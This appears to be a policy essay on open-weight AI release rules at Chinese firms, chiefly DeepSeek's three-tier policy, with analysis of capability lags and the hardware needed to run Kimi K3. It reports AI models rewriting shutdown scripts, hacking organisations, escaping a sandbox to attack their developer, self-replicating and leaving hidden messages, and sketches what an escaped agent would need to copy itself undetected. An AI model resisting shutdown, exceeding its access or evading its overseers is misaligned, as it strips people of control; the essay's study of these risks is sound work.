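UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

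The institute measured the time between one model's release and another's. American laboratories use stronger models internally before releasing them, so China could get more warning of a danger that appears in a prototype than these figures suggest, but only if the laboratory notices the danger and tells someone.

Laboratories have been slow to look for or disclose incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but the company first described this publicly on 5 August, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Anthropic looked for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement, and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

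A three-month delay would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead, or almost half of a seven-month one. Much of the delay came from not noticing, so a promise to report incidents would not be enough. After the attack, the evaluator METR was still urging companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The reporting channel Washington announced during Xi's September visit could help, but only with incidents companies have detected.

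Officials also have to act within the gap. OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on 21 July, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights six days later. Officials may have had good reason to allow the release. The Decoder reported that K3 scored less than half the leading American models' average of about 76% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. But the ministries didn't propose a rule until October, more than three months after their talks with developers were first reported, and that rule would give open releases an automatic licence.

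An informal order could work much faster, but officials would first have to know which Chinese models had the same fault. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments may be wrong, and that an open model that passes a badly set threshold then spreads around the world.

Even a quick warning comes too late for models that are already public. If an American incident reveals a danger in March, officials can hold back a Chinese model due in September, but they can't recall one released the previous autumn that becomes dangerous once somebody retrains it or connects it to better tools. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

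The experts' reasoning also assumes that the same problems will appear in Chinese models in the same order as in American ones. This is fairly likely for hacking skill, which tends to rise with general ability, but less likely for disobedience. A weaker Chinese model with poorer safety training could resist shutdown before a stronger American one does, in which case no American incident would give a warning. The lag is a reason to expect some notice of new capabilities, but it can't replace testing each model before release.

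### Who can run Kimi K3

The Zhipu engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed doubted that many people could run the largest models at a threatening scale. Kimi K3 is a good model for testing this claim. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores its weights in a 4-bit format, according to NVIDIA (2026). The memory needed for the weights is:

- 2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits;
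- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes;
- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per processor = 17.5 processors.

An operator would therefore need at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working memory for the text the model is handling. The published files total about 1,560 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 20. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves a lot of calculation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

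A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running K3 on two servers with 16 processors in total, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. The model took 13 minutes to start and wrote about 17 tokens a second when handling one request. At that speed, one agent could write nearly 1.5 million tokens a day. NVIDIA lists a test on eight newer processors. Moonshot has not published a minimum number of processors, but it recommends 64 or more for commercial use, according to Northflank, a company that helps customers deploy models.

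Hardly anyone can run K3 at home, as the engineer says, but people can rent the hardware. The rental company Vast.ai advertises suitable machines on demand in its guide *Kimi K3*, and a customer can run a modified copy on one without the developer knowing.

Others can pay a company that already hosts the model. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack on a company network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. These prices undermine the engineer's argument when it is applied to small-scale misuse. An attack large enough to threaten a country might need many such attempts and skilled people to direct them.

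The hardware barrier is better protection against an escaped agent. To set up another copy of K3, the agent would have to find powerful servers, move more than a terabyte of data onto them and keep using them without the owner noticing. It might rent them with stolen money, but the rental company could still close its account.

Smaller models can run on less conspicuous hardware. The table repeats the calculation for two other Chinese models, assuming 4 bits per parameter and leaving out working memory.

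| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Processors with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

At this precision, Qwen3.6-27B could run on a good gaming graphics card, although compressing a model can make it less capable. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three continents in the replication test, needs about a hundredth of K3's memory. Developers can also use distillation to transfer some of a large model's skill to a small one. So even if K3 can only run in a data centre, it may help others build smaller models that spread more easily.

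Retraining the largest models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, and Concordia AI and Z.ai expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk from these models. But a single such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified weights for everyone else to use.

### What evidence would change the argument

Researchers could test whether retraining makes a model harder to control by taking one published model, retraining copies of it in the ways that ordinary users do, and comparing them with the developer's hosted version. They would measure how often each version resists shutdown, deceives its operator or exceeds its instructions. If the retrained copies did much worse, Concordia AI and Z.ai would have a reason to add loss of control to their framework. If several generations of models showed no difference, critics of open release would have to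 give up the argument that retraining can accidentally make models harder to control, though they could still object that nobody can recall published weights.

Real incidents could also change minds on either side. Supporters of open release should reconsider if an agent built on published weights kept running for weeks because nobody could find all its copies, particularly if a company hosting the model on its own servers could have stopped it in an hour. They should also worry if a small model copied itself onto well-defended machines, since the scarcity of powerful hardware would then offer little protection.

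Critics of open weights should reconsider if models kept escaping from closed laboratories while many more people ran open models of similar strength without such incidents. That would suggest the main danger lies in how laboratories train and test their models. The comparison would have to allow for differences in reporting, because a large laboratory is more likely to keep logs than someone running a downloaded model on rented machines. Safeguards that survived determined retraining would weaken the critics' case more directly, but Casper and colleagues expect that such safeguards will, at best, make harmful retraining more laborious.

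## Can a release rule satisfy both concerns?

Nobody can recall published weights, so the decision to publish is a developer's last good chance to stop a dangerous open model. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published detailed rules for making that decision. The rules let the company keep publishing most of its models and give it grounds to withhold one that people might lose control of. Their main weakness is that a model can avoid close scrutiny just because a stronger one is already public. Other Chinese firms have also restricted their models, but their announced restrictions target hacking and other misuse, not loss of control.

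### DeepSeek's four risks and three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It starts from research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause large-scale harm, according to 每经网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company approves hosted services and open-weight releases separately, so approval for one does not cover the other.

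程 reported that evaluators ask three questions about each risk, in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Those safeguards can include filters and monitoring for a hosted service but not for open weights, so DeepSeek turns the guardrails off when testing every model it plans to publish.

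The evaluators then compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier, in practice the leading closed models. They do this separately for each risk, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. A model that is mediocre overall could still be the most dangerous one available in biology.

| Tier | The model's position on a given risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
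|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

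In a red-line analysis, evaluators assess how close the risk that remains after safeguards comes to an unacceptable level, regardless of what competitors have released. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work once the weights are public. At L3, it will not publish the weights unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough below the red line.

DeepSeek also promises not to go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. It could then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技.

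To estimate a risk, evaluators record how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain they are, and why. They also record how much the model adds to what people can already do (its marginal contribution) and its cumulative contribution, which presumably means its effect together with other models.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate DeepSeek's models are also organisationally independent of those that manage releases.

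With each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card, which describes the model, its training data and its known limits. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it released the model. After the release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and take complaints through a published contact address.

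One planned safeguard looks weak. DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms listed in the policy, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT License, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. Stricter terms would give DeepSeek a legal claim against a careless company, but they wouldn't stop an agent that had escaped its operator.

The company mostly repeats its earlier reasons for staying open, such as research, innovation and outside inspection. It adds that defenders can customise open models to complement closed systems and so avoid a single point of failure.

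### How the policy would treat V4 Pro

Concordia AI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a week before the policy and contains most of what an evaluator would need to assign a tier. It covers the same risks as the policy but counts chemistry and biology separately. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open model in all five areas, which would place it in L1 for each. DeepSeek could publish the weights without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though the model, without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases.

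This assumes that the tiers compare capabilities, as 刘 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describe them. 程 instead describes L1 as a *risk* below that of the strongest open model. The difference matters because, under DeepSeek's own policy, risk also depends on a model's propensities, the resources it can use and where people deploy it.

If the tiers compare risk in that broader sense, V4 Pro might not be in L1 for every kind of risk. Concordia AI found that it was much more likely than before to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models tested. A strict evaluator could therefore put it in L2 for harmful manipulation. Its tier for loss of control would depend partly on how often GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 rewrite shutdown scripts in the same test.

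Even on the narrower reading, DeepSeek doesn't ignore propensity at L1. Its evaluators put the same three questions to every model, and they could refuse to pass one that kept disabling its off switch. But no published account of the policy specifies what rate of shutdown resistance would be too high, and L1 doesn't require anyone to refer the matter to the committee.

Publishing V4 Pro would still be defensible. Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, so an operator could stop it by switching off the machine. But the most worrying result about loss of control in a DeepSeek model should at least reach the people responsible for overseeing that risk. DeepSeek could require a red-line analysis whenever a model behaves much worse without guardrails, whatever the model's tier.

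### When competitors set the standard

Let *c* be a model's level on one risk, *O* the level of the strongest open model and *F* the level of the frontier. The model is in L1 if *c* < *O*, in L2 if *O* ≤ *c* < *F*, and in L3 if *c* ≥ *F*. Suppose *O* is 50, *F* is 80 and DeepSeek has a model at 60. The model is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a competitor then releases an open model at 65, *O* rises to 65 and DeepSeek's model moves down to L1, although it is no safer than before.

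A competitor with no safety rules could therefore lower the requirements for DeepSeek. If several firms adopted the same policy, only the one about to take the lead would have to do a red-line analysis, and the others could release their models afterwards under L1. Because the frontier moves, a model at 85 would be in L3 today but in L2 after an American laboratory released one at 100.

When the danger is misuse, this is less careless than it sounds. A criminal who wants to break into a company will probably download the strongest model available, so releasing a weaker one adds little to the danger. If DeepSeek withheld it, the company would lose customers and hardly anyone would be safer. The marginal contribution that DeepSeek's evaluators record is meant to measure how much a model adds to the danger.

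The reasoning works less well for loss of control. People choose models for their price, speed or language as well as their capability. If a company runs V4 Pro because it is cheap, any unsafe behavior in V4 Pro is still a risk, even if a more capable model accepts shutdown. Each widely used model adds its own chance of an accident, so evaluators would need to give significant weight to that cumulative risk.

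The looser standard matters most when it drops a model to L1, which removes the need for a red-line analysis. A model that drops from L3 to L2 still needs one. L3 may rarely apply to hacking anyway, since the best open models have been several months behind the frontier.

The comparison with closed models may also err on the side of caution. DeepSeek can test competitors' open models without guardrails, but it usually has to test closed ones through an API that blocks some dangerous requests. This would make the frontier look weaker than it is and put some of DeepSeek's models in too high a tier.

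### Who judges the safety margin

DeepSeek has good reasons to rely on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Benchmarks go out of date, models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a team that knows the pass mark can train a model to meet it. But without a number, a committee can more easily talk itself into a release. DeepSeek's committee will have to judge the margin when a finished model is waiting and competitors are publishing theirs, and some of its members will come from the teams that run the company's products. 程 asks how anyone will quantify the margin.

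At L3, the analysis resembles the safety case that the scientists asked for in Venice in 2024, because the company must show that the model is safe enough before publishing it. But the scientists wanted the safety case to convince other scientists, and wanted states to be able to require approval by independent experts. DeepSeek has to convince only its own committee. It has not committed to publishing its full analyses, so outsiders will have to rely on the summary in the model card.

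Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a biological weapon could be useful to an attacker. DeepSeek could still show the analysis privately to a regulator or an outside evaluator. It let Concordia AI publish an embarrassing result about V4 Pro, so sharing the analysis privately would not be a big change in its practice. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may need to test downloaded models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

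Outsiders would also need the analysis to tell whether DeepSeek was withholding a model for safety or for profit. If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model closed, customers will have to pay for the hosted version, and no other company will be able to offer it more cheaply. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed to make money, and the policy could let DeepSeek do the same while citing safety.

A release rule also comes too late for some of the dangers that worry the scientists. DeepSeek assigns its tiers to models it is considering for release, although it says its framework covers a model's whole life and promises to protect its weights from theft. OpenAI's prototype was still an internal model when it broke into Hugging Face, so a rule of this kind would not have stopped it.

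### What other firms have restricted

Moonshot AI announced a limit of its own on 24 October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but kept the general coding skills.

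Moonshot's rule is also relative, and looser than DeepSeek's in one respect. Moonshot could publish a model that matched the best closed model at hacking without extending the frontier. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would be in L3 and need a documented safety margin.

The British AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so Moonshot seems to have kept its promise. But although Moonshot had deliberately weakened Kimi's hacking skills, the model still reached the level of the leading closed models from a few months earlier.

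The restriction may still have had some effect, because K3.1 Pro might have scored higher without it. Two things probably limited that effect. Finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot had improved those. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model also seems to share its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and to differ mainly in later training. If so, it may have kept some of what K3 learned about hacking before Moonshot removed the data.

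Maier praises Moonshot for a frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. He also notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, 11 days after the launch. Kimi K3's weights had also come out 11 days after its launch, so the interval is not evidence of an extra delay for safety.

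Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4 in November. It removed the model's ability to hack but kept its ability to defend systems, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The two abilities may be hard to separate, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair does much of the same work as an attacker.

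The most striking case is MiniMax's M4, from December 2026. In tests and during reinforcement learning, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and it found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that M4 also combined several flaws to escape a sandbox, gain greater privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its systems afterwards.

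MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved Chinese research institutions. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes the broken ciphers to a separate model, MIM, which the company has not released. CoinLab is a cryptocurrency site, so its claim needs better confirmation.

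This kind of restricted access resembles what the London signatories proposed for dangerous biological capabilities. It also lets a company publish a useful model without publishing everything it could do. How long the restriction lasts depends on whether MiniMax kept the dangerous skills out of the public model or merely trained it not to use them. Giving access only to Chinese institutions also suits the government, which wants to keep valuable technology in China.

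None of MiniMax's reported restrictions concern self-improvement. MiniMax lists "RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones) among the tasks on which M4 leads Chinese and open-source models. MiniMax is advertising progress towards an ability that the scientists wanted developers to approach with great caution. A good benchmark score doesn't put M4 over the Beijing red line on self-improvement, since people may have set every task and approved every step. But under DeepSeek's policy, a model that led all open models in this ability would probably be in L2 for loss of control and need a red-line analysis.

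| Firm | Rule or restriction | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Three tiers, with a documented safety margin for publishing the strongest models | Four risks, including loss of control |
| Z.ai | A framework written with Concordia AI, under which developers suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line | Misuse and accidents; loss of control only for models over a red line |
| Moonshot AI | No open weights that extend the frontier in hacking; cyber data removed from training | Cyberattacks |
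| Tencent | Offensive hacking ability removed from Hy4; two outside safety companies tested the model | Cyberattacks |
| MiniMax | Some capabilities of M4 reserved for approved Chinese institutions | Cyberattacks and code-breaking |
| Alibaba | New restrictions, reported without details | Misuse |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 over the summer and published its framework only in November. The framework is stricter than that release might suggest, and Z.ai's next flagship release will show whether it changes anything. Alibaba has disclosed the least, which matters a great deal because so many developers build on Qwen.

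### Where the rules came from

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They encouraged companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and plan how to respond if a model crossed one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

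Zhipu does not appear to have met that deadline. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI comes closest to what it promised, but it came 21 months late and covers only part of the promise because it deals with open-weight release and largely sets aside loss of control.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made commitments through an industry alliance that included setting up safety teams, testing their models and being more transparent. These were easier to keep than the Seoul commitments because they did not require a company to say in advance when it would stop.

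In September 2025, DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 and V3 in *Nature*, the first peer-reviewed study by a major AI company of its own models' risks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The tests found that open models are especially vulnerable to malicious attacks. DeepSeek also reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks that year, but it did not disclose the scope or timing.

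Experts told Digitimes that Chinese firms keep quiet about risks because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage market confidence. American companies, by contrast, use risk reports partly to attract investors. If these concerns were the obstacle for Chinese firms in 2025, they had weakened by November 2026, when DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish the shutdown results.

For its red lines, DeepSeek's policy refers to the categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The first version, from July 2025, sets yellow lines and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend deployment or even development. When the laboratory first tested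 models against these limits, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

DeepSeek uses red lines in its policy, but it uses the comparison with other models, rather than a yellow line, to decide which models need a closer look. A fixed yellow line would have the advantage of staying where it is when a competitor publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek could require a red-line analysis for any model at or above the lower of *O* and the yellow line, *Y*. This would take more work. If most models are already over the yellow line for manipulation, nearly every release would need an analysis of that risk.

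European law is another likely influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's list is almost identical, so loss of control may be in the policy partly because European regulators expect it, not only because Chinese scientists warned about it. The two influences are hard to separate because scientists from several countries have promoted the same categories.

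### Has loss of control ever stopped a Chinese release?

No Chinese firm has publicly delayed or withheld a model because people might lose control of it. Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax restricted their models because of what users might do with them. Ma's article lists DeepSeek among the firms that have delayed releasing their parameters, but gives no example of a DeepSeek model. The policy only requires the company to consider a staged release at L2.

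M4 comes closest, because a model that escapes from its sandbox and attacks its developer's systems without instructions could be an example of loss of control. If MiniMax's testers had asked M4 to try, the result would show only that it had the skill. Ma describes it as an ability that M4 demonstrated, which fits a requested test better than an uninstructed attack. MiniMax has not said that it held anything back because M4 disobeyed.

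American companies have gone further, though they delayed training rather than release. OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work, 刘 reported. Chinese firms may have had less reason to do this because their models are somewhat weaker. A firm could also have held back a model without telling anyone.

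There are reasons to suspect that the policies are for show. Firms write the rules, judge their own compliance and face no penalty for breaking a promise. DeepSeek's policy would probably have allowed the release of V4 Pro with little extra scrutiny, and Moonshot's policy did not stop it from publishing the open model most capable at hacking that the British institute had tested. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce such commitments strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

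But some of the measures have downsides for the companies. Moonshot and Tencent deliberately made their models worse at something customers want, and MiniMax admitted that M4 could attack the company's own infrastructure. A firm interested only in appearances could have published a statement of principles instead. DeepSeek has also made promises that outsiders can check, at least in part. Everyone will be able to see if its next model card lacks the required statement, or if independent testers find dangers that the card leaves out.

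Liu Wei, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that the firms were not abandoning open source but setting "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". This seems accurate for cyberattacks, but only DeepSeek's and Z.ai's rules include a threshold for loss of control, and those thresholds exist mainly on paper.

A release rule can probably meet the firms' needs, because they could still publish most of their models. It could also satisfy the scientists, but only if it covered behaviour as well as capability and let someone outside the firm check the result. Neither change would require DeepSeek to give up open weights. The first serious test will come when DeepSeek has a model that is better than every open competitor in one of the company's four risk areas. The committee will then have to vote on a release that the company has strong commercial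 reasons to approve.
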